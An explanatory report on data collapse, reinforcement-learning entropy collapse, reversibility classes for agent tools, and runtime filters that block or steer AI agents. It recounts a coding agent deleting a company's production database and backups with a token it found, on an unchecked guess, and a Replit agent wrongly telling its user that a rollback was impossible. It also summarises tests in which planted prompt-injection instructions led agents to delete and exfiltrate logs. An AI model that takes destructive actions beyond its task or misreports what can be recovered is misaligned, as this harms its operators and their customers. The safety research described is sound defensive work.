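Most researchers now accept that successive models trained on their predecessors' output need not get worse without limit if the original data stays in the training data or some fresh data is added. It is still unclear how much of this data is needed to learn efficiently and preserve rare groups, and the evidence comes from simple mathematical models and small networks.

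### Answers that a model stops trying

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning on the models' own attempts. The model tries a problem several times, and training raises the probability of the attempts that score well. An approach the model never tries gets no score, so training cannot reinforce it, even if it would work.

In the standard method (policy gradient), the average push that an action receives is

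π(a) × A(a),

where π(a) is the probability of the action and A(a) is how much better than average its results are. Of two equally good actions, the one that is 100 times rarer gets a hundredth of the push. An action with a probability of 1% turns up at least once in 100 attempts 63% of the time. At 0.01%, that falls to 1%. The probability never reaches exactly zero, so strictly speaking the state is not absorbing, but no training run is long enough to rediscover an action with a probability of one in a trillion.

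Researchers track this loss through the entropy of the model's choice of next token. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from such training, reports that a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. The effect of this fall compounds with each token in an answer. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the effective number of different 100-token sequences fell from about 150 million to about 1,100. In *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), three standard training methods substantially reduced the variety of answers to mathematics problems.

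Training is meant to narrow a model's behavior to some extent, since a model that has found the right method should use it. This narrowing becomes harmful when the model settles too early. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) shows that many common algorithms reduce entropy by default, and that even numerical precision affects how fast. The paper tests two remedies. One adjusts the credit each action receives, and the other adjusts the limits on how far a single update can move an action's probability. Models trained with these remedies performed better and could still learn in new environments afterwards.

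The older remedy is the entropy bonus, which the pendulum agents in the previous section also received. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a fixed bonus does not prevent collapse in language models, and describes methods that reward rarely seen answers instead. According to *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026), entropy bonuses can also make training unstable or limit the reward the model achieves.

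*Long-MDR* (2026), on training research agents, lets the collapse happen and then reverses it. When a monitor detects a sustained fall in entropy and a reward that has stopped rising, training returns to the last copy of the model saved before the collapse. It then resumes with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. Waiting for the collapse avoids disturbing the early stage of training, when the model is still exploring well. The method makes a nearly absorbing state recoverable, but it takes some extra computing time and works only if the earlier copy was kept.

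### What has to survive

If a model collapses after training on generated data, its developer can train another from the original dataset, which serves the same purpose as a saved copy of the model. Recovery therefore depends on whether that dataset still exists, and hardly at all on how badly the model has collapsed. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading AI companies already hold large collections of data from before generated text became common. Shumailov and colleagues warn that this gives early developers an advantage over newcomers, who may find such data increasingly hard to obtain.

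An old archive contains nothing about later events, so developers also need new human text and a way to recognise it. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that companies share the information needed to trace where text came from. Without that information, developers have limited options. *SynthSentry* (2026) observes that existing remedies assume that the developer controls the training loop, knows which model generated the data, or has labels for it, and that somebody who downloads a large collection of web pages may meet none of these conditions.

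Turgeman and Tirer calculate that in a pool of a million samples, 90% of them generated, the real samples would be about a thousand times as useful on their own as in the mixture. If 99% are generated, the gain is smaller, because even a perfect detector would find little real data to keep.

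## A coding agent that deleted a company's database

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database and recent backups of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. For two days, PocketOS worked as though it had lost three months of data. Then Railway, which hosted the database, restored it. PocketOS had to depend on somebody else's archive, whereas a developer whose model collapses can go back to one it kept itself.

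Most of the evidence comes from PocketOS and Railway, and each had reason to blame the other. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* the day after the deletion. Abdelwahab gave Railway's account three days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Early news reports such as Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) mostly retell Crane's post, so they do not confirm it.

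### One command

By Crane's account, the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. When it found that login credentials didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, a virtual disk on Railway's servers. That required a token, which works like a password for software, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account. The volume held the production database, which customers were using, and the agent deleted it in nine seconds with a single command to Railway, volumeDelete.

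Railway confirms the command, the stored token and the immediate deletion. Crane's account is the only source for the nature of the task and the nine-second figure. The evidence for the agent's motive is weaker, because it comes from an explanation the agent wrote when Crane asked for one. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what led to the command.

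An agent can also be wrong about whether damage is permanent. *Production Guardrails for AI*, a page by Galileo, which sells such guardrails, describes an earlier deletion by an agent on the coding platform Replit. The agent told its user that a rollback was impossible, but it worked when the user tried it.

Crane writes that every Railway token carried full powers. Railway's Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, some limited to one project or environment, but concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. For the corrector, the agent's command was a disturbance, and the token determined how large it could be. A token limited to staging would probably have kept the production database out of reach, whatever the agent guessed.

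The backups were deleted along with the database because, according to Crane, Railway stored them in the same volume. The newest backup PocketOS could access was three months old. Crane restored it, but when people arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct them from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

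### Two days without an answer

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, in a public post within ten minutes of the deletion. More than 30 hours later, Crane wrote that Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway's first messages indicated that nothing could be recovered, but Crane's own post does not support that.

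On Sunday, Crane announced that the data was back. Crane and Cooper both said the restoration took 30 minutes from the time they got in touch (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). Nearly all of the two days therefore passed before the right person started on the repair.

Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer, including those who set up no backups themselves. The deletion had also made PocketOS's own backups look unavailable on the web page where customers manage their systems. Neither Abdelwahab nor Cooper says which copy the engineers used.

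Eleven days earlier, another customer had received a very different answer after deleting the wrong volume with the same command. The customer asked whether any copy survived, and a Railway employee replied that the command deletes a volume immediately and permanently (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgres volume lost*). The thread mentions no AI agent and reports no recovery. If Railway was already keeping disaster backups for everyone, a copy of this customer's data may have existed too.

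### Irreversible for whom?

Three states are enough to describe what happened:

```
1  the database is running
2  the database is deleted, but Railway holds a copy
3  no copy is left
```

After the deletion, PocketOS was in state 2. None of Crane's own controls could return it to state 1, so Crane's recoverable region contained only state 1. Railway could restore the copy, so its recoverable region contained states 1 and 2. The provider could therefore reverse the same loss that its customer could not.

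Showing that an error is irreversible for everyone is much harder than showing that its victim cannot reverse it, because one must rule out the controls of everyone who might help. The dashboard looked the same in states 2 and 3, so Crane could not even tell those two apart.

Treating Railway's controls as Crane's would be just as wrong. A customer can only ask Railway to use them, and the customer in the 13 April case asked and got nothing. Railway's controls also depend on other companies. On 20 May 2026, less than a month after the PocketOS incident, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account and took its systems offline, according to a note added to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024). Google Cloud had deleted that fund's systems by mistake. Google's copies in other regions did not prevent the loss, and the fund recovered because it had a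 backup with a different company.

As with the lake, whether the damage was reversible also depends on how long people can wait. PocketOS recovered if it only had to get its data back eventually, but if every booking had to be honoured on the day, some failures were already permanent before Cooper stepped in.

### A television series with no working backup

In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* because the finished edit had vanished from the production company's server. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarises the first newspaper report, in which unnamed sources blamed an AI agent and put the loss at many hundreds of days of work. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 investigated and found that human error was responsible and AI was not involved. The case is therefore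 poor evidence about AI agents, but it shows what happens when there is no hidden copy.

The production company's backup had failed, and no provider supplied another. The raw footage survived, so the editors could edit the season again, but the original edit is probably gone for good. Gil (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, reports that the premiere moved from 22 November to 2027. This counts as recovery if the producers just need a season they can broadcast, but not if they need that particular edit.

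Whether a person or a program had deleted the data made no difference to the repair. The same was true when William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages and lost a year of lecture notes and a syllabus. The file-sharing service Dropbox still had them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

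### Forty-eight hours to change one's mind

Before the incident, customers had 48 hours to cancel a volume deletion made on Railway's dashboard, but there was no such delay when a program sent volumeDelete. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes and also delays deleting the backups. volumeDelete now marks the volume, and Abdelwahab's code schedules the actual deletion for later.

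The 48-hour delay adds a state between "running" and "deleted" from which the customer can return without Railway's help. It doesn't make the agent's guess more accurate. Crane noticed the loss within minutes, so cancelling the deletion would have been easy under the new rule. The delay is less useful for a volume that somebody checks once a week, because if the deletion comes at a random time, the next check falls within 48 hours in only two cases out of seven.

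Delaying deletion also causes problems. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer could not set up a replacement because the old volume still counted towards a resource limit. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, another customer, meirelon, saw deleted volumes still listed, concluded that the deletion had failed and kept repeating it. Railway replied that the volumes were in the 48-hour window and that it had emailed a link for cancelling the deletion. An agent that misread the list in the same way might look for a more forceful way to delete the volumes.

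### Undo, compensation and checkpoints

To *undo* an action is to restore the earlier state. This requires a record of that state, such as a *checkpoint* (a copy saved at one moment) or a journal that logs each operation before it runs. *Compensation* is a further action that leads to a different state the owner accepts as equivalent. A shop that refunds a mistaken charge has compensated for it, but both transactions remain on the customer's statement.

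Undoing one person's mistake can destroy another person's work. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, had a program edit a text file, then made a second edit to a different paragraph, as a colleague might. Restoring the copy saved before the program's edit erased the second edit in all four versions of the test. A merge that compared the saved, edited and current files removed only the program's change. When both edits touched the same line, the merge stopped and left the file as it was. PocketOS must have faced this problem on a larger scale. It had been running on an old backup with bookings rebuilt by hand, so simply restoring Friday's database would have erased Saturday's repairs.

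A checkpoint also restores only the state it recorded. Suppose an agent pays an invoice and its operator then restores it to a checkpoint from before the payment. The money has still left the account, but the agent has no record of the payment and may pay again. Waghmare and Sufi cite ACRFence, a system that keeps a separate list of irreversible effects for this reason.

To undo a file deletion, a payment or the disclosure of a secret, a corrector would have to control different things. A deletion is final only when the last copy is gone. If three copies each have an independent 1 in 10 chance of failing, the chance of losing all of them is 1 in 1,000. PocketOS's recent backups didn't give it this protection, because the agent's command deleted them along with the database.

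After a payment, the money still exists, but in an account the payer does not control. Getting it back takes a willing recipient, a bank or a court. A refund can compensate for the payment if the recipient agrees and the costs are known in advance, but it may not cover consequences in the meantime, such as a missed rent payment.

Reversing a disclosure would mean destroying every copy that outsiders hold. If three people receive a secret and each has a 90% chance of destroying their copy, the chance that all three do is 73%, and it falls with each additional reader. Vanlightly points out in *Remediation* that an email cannot be unread. Backups make deletion safer, but they don't help against disclosure, and they give the secret more places to leak from. The owner can sometimes make the secret worthless instead, for example by replacing a leaked password, which a company can do within minutes.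 This isn't possible with a patient's medical history.

### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi turned these distinctions into a scale for the tools that AI agents use. They applied it to 536 tools on 20 servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software.

| Class | What recovery takes | Tools | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
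| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside has changed | 333 | Act |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state can be put back exactly | 31 | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an accepted equivalent at a limited, known cost | 18 | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 | Ask every time |
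| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | 115 | Never act alone |

Of the 203 tools that change anything, 57% are in R4. These are draft labels for a selection of tools, and they don't measure how often agents take irreversible actions in practice. Unclassified tools go into R4 by default.

A command is R1 if somebody recorded the whole earlier state, the *principal* can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. The principal is the actor whose powers are being assessed, so the same command can belong to different classes for different actors. With Crane as the principal, the old volumeDelete was at least R3, because recovery needed Railway's staff. The 48-hour delay brings it close to R1 if the customer cancels before anybody acts on the missing data.

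Conditions like these are hard to infer from a tool's name. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored text typed in a simple form, but Safari did not. All three browsers lost text typed in a more elaborate text editor.

Assigning the labels takes considerable judgement. In the paper's own review, Sufi rated 148 of the tools and matched the draft label on only 75, giving a higher class to 67 and a lower one to six. Sufi is a co-author and approved 139 of the ratings in batches from an AI's suggestions, so the check was not independent. The disagreement was worst for R1, where it matters most because R1 is the only class in which an agent may change something without asking or having a budget. Sufi agreed with that label on one of 31 tools. The ratings differed partly over whether to count possible outside observers and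 who could carry out the recovery.

### What the guard would have stopped

Waghmare and Sufi also tested a guard that asks for approval before any action in classes R2 to R4. Once an agent has read data, the guard also assigns R4 to any action that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. Such actions include opening a web page, because an agent can leak a secret by putting it in the address it requests.

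Researchers tested the guard by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on two sets of test tasks. In 949 of these runs, the material the agent read contained planted malicious instructions. The attack succeeded in 47 of them, and the researchers could tie 29 of those successes to a particular action. The guard would have required approval before that action in all 29. A simpler rule, which requires approval before anything that writes data, would have done so in 18.

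All 11 extra catches come from one group of tasks, modelled on the workplace messaging service Slack, and depend on treating web pages as a possible leak. Without that assumption, the guard's total is also 18.

Over the 1,209 harmless runs, the guard asked for approval 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times. The totals are close because the two rules behaved identically on many tasks. In the 21 harmless runs of messaging tasks, where the guard had its advantage, it asked 47 times, 38% more than the simpler rule's 34.

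Both rules interrupt harmless runs often, with about 1.6 approval requests per run. Of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished under the guard without a request. F-16 pilots ignored or switched off warnings that came too often, and a busy developer may well approve requests without reading them. Nobody answered any requests in the replay, so we can't tell from it how many attacks people would have stopped. The classes also don't account for how likely an irreversible action is, which some of the filters in the next section are designed to bound.

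## Filters that stop an AI agent before harm becomes unavoidable

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, propose a filter between an agent and its tools that permits only certain actions in each state. This limits the probability of irreversible harm over a whole task. Auto-GCAS can simulate an aircraft's motion from known physics, but nobody has equations for what a file system or a payment service will do next, so Baheri and Wei estimate the probability of each outcome from logs of agents' past actions.

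### From a transcript to a few facts

An agent built on a language model chooses its next action from the whole transcript, meaning every prompt, tool call and reply so far. Transcripts are almost never alike, so counting what happened after each one is no use. Baheri and Wei replace the transcript with the answers to a few yes-or-no questions that an engineer picks. The four questions in their file-system test are whether the agent is in the protected directory, has write access, has received confirmation, and has issued a destructive call. Four answers give at most 16 states, few enough to count what follows each action in each state.

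The filter is a list of permitted actions for every state. One action, halt, is always on the list. It ends the task and hands control to a person. The method rests on four assumptions:

- The yes-or-no facts and the agent's action fix the odds of the next state, and nothing else in the transcript changes them.
- Unsafe states are absorbing.
- Halting is a safe stop from every state that is not already unsafe.
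- The environment responds to the action, whichever agent took it.

If the odds were available, the rest would be a backward calculation like the one for the aircraft, with a probability of harm in place of a margin. Let Vₖ(s) be the highest probability of harm within k more actions, starting from state s. It is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 after a halt. Elsewhere,

Vₖ(s) = max over permitted actions a, of the sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × Vₖ₋₁(s′).

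The maximum assumes that the agent always picks the most dangerous permitted action. No real agent can be more dangerous than this, so an operator can replace one language model with another without repeating the calculation.

To estimate P, Baheri and Wei count outcomes in the logs and then allow for sampling error. The engineer has to list every state that an action can lead to, though not how likely each one is. Suppose an action has m possible results and n recorded uses, and there are R uncertain combinations of state and action altogether. With probability at least 1 − δ, the absolute errors in the estimated odds for each combination add up to no more than

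β = √( (2/n) × ln( (2ᵐ − 2) × R / δ ) ).

To find the worst-case probabilities consistent with the logs, the calculation moves β/2 of the probability from the safest results to the most dangerous one. If an action has too few recorded uses, the calculation gives its worst listed result a probability of 1.

The engineer must fix n before looking at the logs, and the program discards any observations beyond that number. This wastes data, but the formula requires a number of observations that doesn't depend on the results. If an agent repeats an action after one result and moves on after another, the results affect how many observations there are. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest earlier method, which avoids this problem by drawing a set number of samples from a simulator. A company with an agent already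 at work is more likely to have logs than a simulator.

### A certificate worked by hand

For example, an agent that maintains a website might have four states: *ordinary*, *exposed* (it can change the live files), *harmed* and *stopped*. Its logs contain 10,000 edits from the ordinary state, of which 90% left the agent there and 10% left it exposed, and 10,000 writes from the exposed state, of which 99% returned it to ordinary and 1% caused harm. No agent has ever tried a deletion while exposed, but the engineer lists both ordinary and harmed as possible results.

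Each of the three actions has two possible results, so m = 2 and R = 3. With δ = 0.05, β is 0.031, and the calculation moves about 0.0155 of the probability to the worse result. An edit then leads to the exposed state with probability 11.5%, and a write causes harm with probability 2.5%. The calculation treats a delete as certain to cause harm because there is no evidence against it.

Suppose the filter forbids deleting in the exposed state. The risk then builds up as follows.

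| Actions left | Highest risk from ordinary | Highest risk from exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.29% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 0.55% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 0.82% | 3.1% |

With two actions left, for example, the agent can become exposed and then write, which gives 0.115 × 0.025, or 0.29%. For a task of four actions, the certificate is 0.82%. Treating the logged frequencies as exact would give 0.28%, and the difference allows for sampling error. With only 1,000 recorded uses of each action, the certificate would be 2.4%.

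If the filter permits the delete, the certificate rises to 31%, the chance of becoming exposed while there is still time for one more action. Blocking that one action in one state accounts for nearly all of the filter's effect on the certificate, and the agent can still do its ordinary work.

For larger problems, Baheri and Wei's program forbids one action at a time until the certificate falls within a chosen budget, starting with the actions whose removal reduces risk most for the least loss to an agent doing its job. They don't claim that the result is the least restrictive filter possible, and *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) proves that any safe filter of this probabilistic kind must block some agents that would have stayed within the budget. Suppose, for example, that a task is equally likely to follow either of two routes, and each route offers a shortcut with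 an 8% risk. An agent that would take only one of the shortcuts has an overall risk of 4%, and an agent that would take both has a risk of 8%. With a budget of 5%, only the second agent is too dangerous, but the two can behave identically on any one route.

### No unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a grid of 49 squares with a dangerous block in the middle, where they could calculate the true risk. From 12,000 logged episodes, the program built a filter with a certified risk of 7.2%. The true risk against the worst possible agent was 0.9%. They repeated the test with 100 fresh sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk was below the certified risk every time. The certificates were therefore valid but overstated the risk, by a factor of about nine with the larger logs. Because of this caution, the first filter forbade half of all combinations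 of state and action. Using the discarded observations would have cut that to a quarter.

The next test used a simulated file system in which the agent had to make an authorised change to production files. The logs came from a competent agent that had never done anything dangerous. One comparison filter treated the observed frequencies as exact, so it gave unseen hazards a probability of zero. It certified zero risk, but a hostile agent caused harm every time with this filter in place. Another filter blocked anything that appeared fewer than ten times in the logs, which was safe but ruled out 80% of the combinations. Baheri and Wei's filter was just as safe and ruled out 4%.

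They then put language models behind that filter without refitting it. In 30% of episodes on average, the first file the model read contained a planted instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. When a model proposed a forbidden action, the program blocked it and prompted the model again, halting the task at the fourth block in a row. Seven agents, including these five, ran 150 episodes each. Temperature sets how randomly a model picks its words.

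| Agent | Unsafe, no filter | Unsafe, filter | Task done, no filter | Task done, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted program | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, temperature 0 | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, temperature 0 | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, temperature 0 | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, temperature 1 | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

At temperature 0, the 7B model was unsafe only under attack, when it followed the planted instruction in 31 of 39 episodes. The filter stopped all 31 by blocking one delete in each. The 3B model tended to change file permissions before it had confirmation. When the filter blocked that, the model often got the confirmation it had skipped and then finished the job.

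With the filter in place, none of the seven agents was unsafe in any of the 1,050 episodes. If the true rate of unsafe outcomes were p, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁵⁰, which is 5% when p is 0.285%. Baheri and Wei therefore give an upper bound of 0.29% at 95% confidence, averaged over the seven agents. The result is still consistent with nearly three unsafe outcomes a day in a service that handles 1,000 such tasks daily. Some of the episodes also provide very little evidence, because the scripted program was never unsafe in the first place, and the 1.5B model at temperature 0 began every episode with a forbidden action and ended every one with a halt.

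The certificate is much stronger evidence than the count if its assumptions hold. For this filter the certified risk was 0.00, so an unsafe outcome would probably have come from a mistake in the code or in the list of possible results. But Baheri and Wei wrote the sandbox themselves and knew its rules. It is unclear whether the assumptions would hold in a company's real systems.

### Recovery instead of refusal

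The filter just described can only block actions. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built a guardrail that replaces a dangerous action with a better one. They adapted the latent-space method that kept a robot from spilling sweets, using a language model's encoding of the recent text and actions as the latent state. The *latent safe set* contains every latent state from which some policy avoids failure forever, so it is the viability kernel as far as the encoding can represent it.

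A small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, learns by trial and error in a simulator to estimate Q, the value function after each possible action. If Q is negative for the proposed action, the guardrail replaces it with the action that has the highest Q. The margin function measures outcomes, such as the distance to an obstacle or the money left in a budget, so a harmless-looking sentence can still count as dangerous.

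In the driving test, a simulated car moves at constant speed past two obstacles on a narrow road. The agent receives information as text and can only steer. When the guardrail steered by itself, the car reached the end safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. With a version that had direct access to the car's position, it reached the end safely in 85.2% and failed in 13.2%. GPT-5, at its minimum reasoning setting and with no special training, reached the end in 39.5%.

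Pandya and colleagues then used the guardrail as a filter for three other language models. They mainly compared it with LlamaGuard, a block-only guardrail that they retrained to recognise actions that would cause an immediate crash. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation stopped whenever it blocked an action. Pandya and colleagues call this cheating, since nobody can freeze a real car in front of an obstacle. The share of cars that reached the end was no higher than with no guardrail.

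Adding a recovery policy to LlamaGuard hardly helped. One such policy reached the end in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way, but when it took over only at LlamaGuard's signal, it was often too late to save the car. The alarm in state 3 of the deletion example has the same problem, since it sounds before the failure but after the last choice that could prevent it. A recovery policy needs a monitor that activates it while it can still succeed, so Pandya and colleagues train the two together.

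Their own monitor accepted 44% of the actions after which its recovery policy failed. Near the edge of the kernel, a single wrongly accepted action may make harm unavoidable.

The shopping test gave the agent a $50 budget and a limited number of moves before checkout. In one case the agent could remove five items, and the total would fall below $50 only if it removed the most expensive ones. An untrained model used a move on a cheap item, which made overspending unavoidable several moves before checkout. The guardrail kept seven of eight carts within budget. GPT-4o also kept seven within budget without training for the task, and three smaller Llama models kept four or five. With so few carts, the difference between five and seven could easily be luck.

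In the third test, the guardrail advised a driver, played by another language model. It stepped in only when the driver's intended action looked unsafe.

| Driver | Reached the end alone | Reached the end with advice | Failed with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 44.9% | 64.2% | 25.4% |
| Listens only to urgent advice | 26.4% | 41.6% | 57.1% |

The guardrail had a large advantage in these tests because the researchers gave it the correct steering action, so it only had to find persuasive words. Even so, more than half of the runs with the reluctant driver failed. An adviser has only as much control as the listener allows, so a state it could recover from by steering may be unrecoverable when it can only give advice.

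Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, give a rough measure of how much refusal reduces task completion in more ordinary tasks. Their monitor reduces an agent's behaviour to yes-or-no facts, as Baheri and Wei's method does, and learns a Markov chain from past runs. It steps in when the predicted chance of staying safe falls too low. With simulated household robots, prompting the agent to reconsider cut unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the original task completion. Halting the agent cut unsafe behaviour by 94% but left more tasks unfinished. In driving tests, the monitor warned of violations up to 15.8 seconds ahead at a setting that raised no false alarms. Because the chain describes how the recorded agents tend to behave, its predictions could be wrong for a new agent that behaves differently, a problem Baheri and Wei avoid by assuming a worst-case agent.

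### Steering a sentence away from offence

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies backward reachability to the text that a language model writes. In its method, BRT-Align, the state is the model's internal encoding of the latest token, and failure is text that a separate classifier rates as offensive. A small network learns to predict the lowest safety margin that the rest of the reply will reach. If the predicted margin is too low, the program tries random changes of limited size to the encoding and keeps the one with the best predicted margin. Otherwise, it leaves the encoding unchanged.

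On Llama2-7b, the main version of BRT-Align flagged 98% of replies that became offensive and passed 75% of those that didn't. Of two earlier methods, one flagged almost every reply and the other almost none. Across five models, BRT-Align flagged replies an average of 7 to 10 tokens before they became offensive.

A 25% false alarm rate is high when most replies are harmless. About 14% of Llama2-7b's replies to one set of test prompts were offensive, so at the rates above, 1,000 replies would produce about 139 correct alarms and 215 false ones. Halting the model at each alarm would cut off more harmless replies than offensive ones, which makes steering the better use of the warning.

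Karnik and Bansal tested steering on prompts that had led to offensive replies. Steering made between 54% (Falcon-7B) and 85% (Qwen2-1.5B) of the replies inoffensive, compared with 12% to 48% for the earlier methods. Some steered replies made less sense than the originals. For example, one model that had been about to ask a disturbing question instead asked how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm". Across all prompts, the share of inoffensive replies rose less, from 92.0% to 96.8% for Qwen2-1.5B and from 98.1% to 98.3% for gpt-oss-20b.

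The same classifier defined failure during training and scored the results, so part of the improvement may come from text that merely gets past it. It detects only offensive language, so polite but dangerous instructions could pass as safe.

Karnik and Bansal compute the value function without any control, so the harm they describe as inevitable in a flagged reply is inevitable only if nobody intervenes. The success of their steering shows that many flagged states were recoverable. A flag means that the model is heading for failure, which can happen even when it is deep inside the recoverable region.

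### When stopping causes the crash

Baheri and Wei's third assumption, the safe stop, puts every state that is not yet unsafe in the viability kernel, so the filter doesn't have to check for a point of no return before the harm itself. The assumption also guarantees that a certifiable filter always exists, since a filter that permits only halting has zero risk.

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, apply Aubin's viability theory to AI agents and make the same assumption more openly. Their system, RiskGate, tracks measures such as how far an agent's behaviour has drifted from its normal pattern. It may tighten the agent's limits or activate a kill switch, but it may never loosen the limits by itself. Their proof that the viability kernel is never empty assumes that stopped states are acceptable and that the kill switch is always available, so the system stops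 the agent whenever it is about to leave the acceptable region.

The same proof would work for any agent in any surroundings, including Pandya's car. Marín and Chaudhary call their theorem "deliberately weak" and say they do not model what follows a stop. A stronger theorem would show that the agent can stay within its limits without the kill switch, but this would require the system to tighten faster than the agent drifts. They leave that as a hypothesis and have not yet measured how well RiskGate works.

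For many office tasks, it is reasonable to assume that stopping the agent does no irreversible harm. If a filter had halted the PocketOS agent before it sent its delete command, the worst result would have been an unfinished job. Pandya's car, however, cannot brake, so it hits the obstacle if a filter blocks the turn towards safety. Marín and Chaudhary describe too much restriction as "costly but reversible" and too little as irreversible, but in the car, wrongly blocking a turn is as irreversible as wrongly permitting one.

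Wang, Poskitt and colleagues describe a household robot that turns on the stove and then goes to fetch a parcel from the porch. They suggest that the robot return to the kitchen, switch off the stove remotely or ask a person for help. A filter that only halted the robot on the porch would leave the stove on, and the pot would boil dry.

The hand-worked example shows how a filter could increase the risk of harm. Suppose halting in the exposed state causes harm 5% of the time, perhaps because it leaves a live file half written, while the worst-case risk of the next write is 2.5%. If the filter stops an agent that would have finished the write, it doubles the immediate risk. Forbidding every action except halting no longer brings the certificate to zero, and a budget below 5% may be impossible to meet from that state.

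*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) builds a second form of the assumption into a general theory of such filters, in which a blocked action has no outside effect and so blocking can never break a rule. This works for rules about what an agent must not do. Ray proves that it fails for a rule such as "every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation". Once the payment has gone through, a filter cannot take it back, and blocking further actions won't produce the confirmation, so an agent with such obligations can do harm by being idle.

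A filter also has to stop the agent in time. RiskGate predicts when an agent will leave the acceptable region by extending the recent trend in a weighted average of three safety measures. This prediction tends to be late, although Marín and Chaudhary call it conservative, because the average can still look acceptable after one of the measures has failed. In their example, a lending agent treats a minority group worse and worse. The trend in the average predicts trouble after about 1,219 more operations, but the agent breaches the fairness limit after about 181. A separate check on the disparity catches the problem, and without that check the forecast would be dangerously reassuring.

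Engineers can often restore a safe stop by making the system act earlier. A car can stop safely as long as it keeps enough road ahead to brake, and the robot could stop safely if it switched off the stove before leaving the kitchen. The filter then has to keep the system out of states without a safe stop, or let it enter them only with a recovery plan whose chance of success the filter has estimated. This brings back the search for the viability kernel, which was unnecessary under the assumption that a safe stop is always available.

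### Missing facts, missing outcomes and people who react

The yes-or-no facts can leave out something important. Baheri and Wei test for this by checking whether the odds of the next state depend on the previous state as well as the current one. In the file-system test, they found no such dependence in any of the 15 combinations with enough data. When they removed the fact about confirmation, they found dependence in four of seven. They stress that such a test can reject a set of facts but never prove it complete, partly because it covers only actions that appear in the logs.

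The PocketOS deletion is an example of what such a filter could miss. If the facts had included "working in staging" but not what the agent's token could access, a deletion would have looked routine. Past deletions in staging would have supported that judgment until the first one made with the wrong token.

If the hidden dependence is small, the engineer can declare a tolerance for it, which widens the error allowance. In the hand-worked example, a tolerance of 0.01 raises the certificate from 0.8% to 1.0%. A tolerance of 0.18, the dependence that Baheri and Wei measured after removing the confirmation fact, raises it to 6.2%.

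The list of possible results matters even more. Baheri and Wei's filter handled hazards that had never appeared in the logs, but only because somebody had listed those hazards as possible. If the engineer in the example had listed "ordinary" as the only result of a delete, the formula would have treated that result as certain, with no error allowance, and the filter would have permitted a delete even if no agent had ever tried one. Baheri and Wei acknowledge that leaving out a possible result breaks the guarantee.

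Listing every state as a possible result of every action is always valid, but it raises the certificate. In the example, the certificate for four actions would rise from 0.8% to 7.0%, because each ordinary edit would carry a small allowance for sudden harm, although none of the 10,000 recorded edits caused any. To avoid this, the engineer has to use knowledge of the system to rule out some results, and the certificate then depends on that knowledge being correct.

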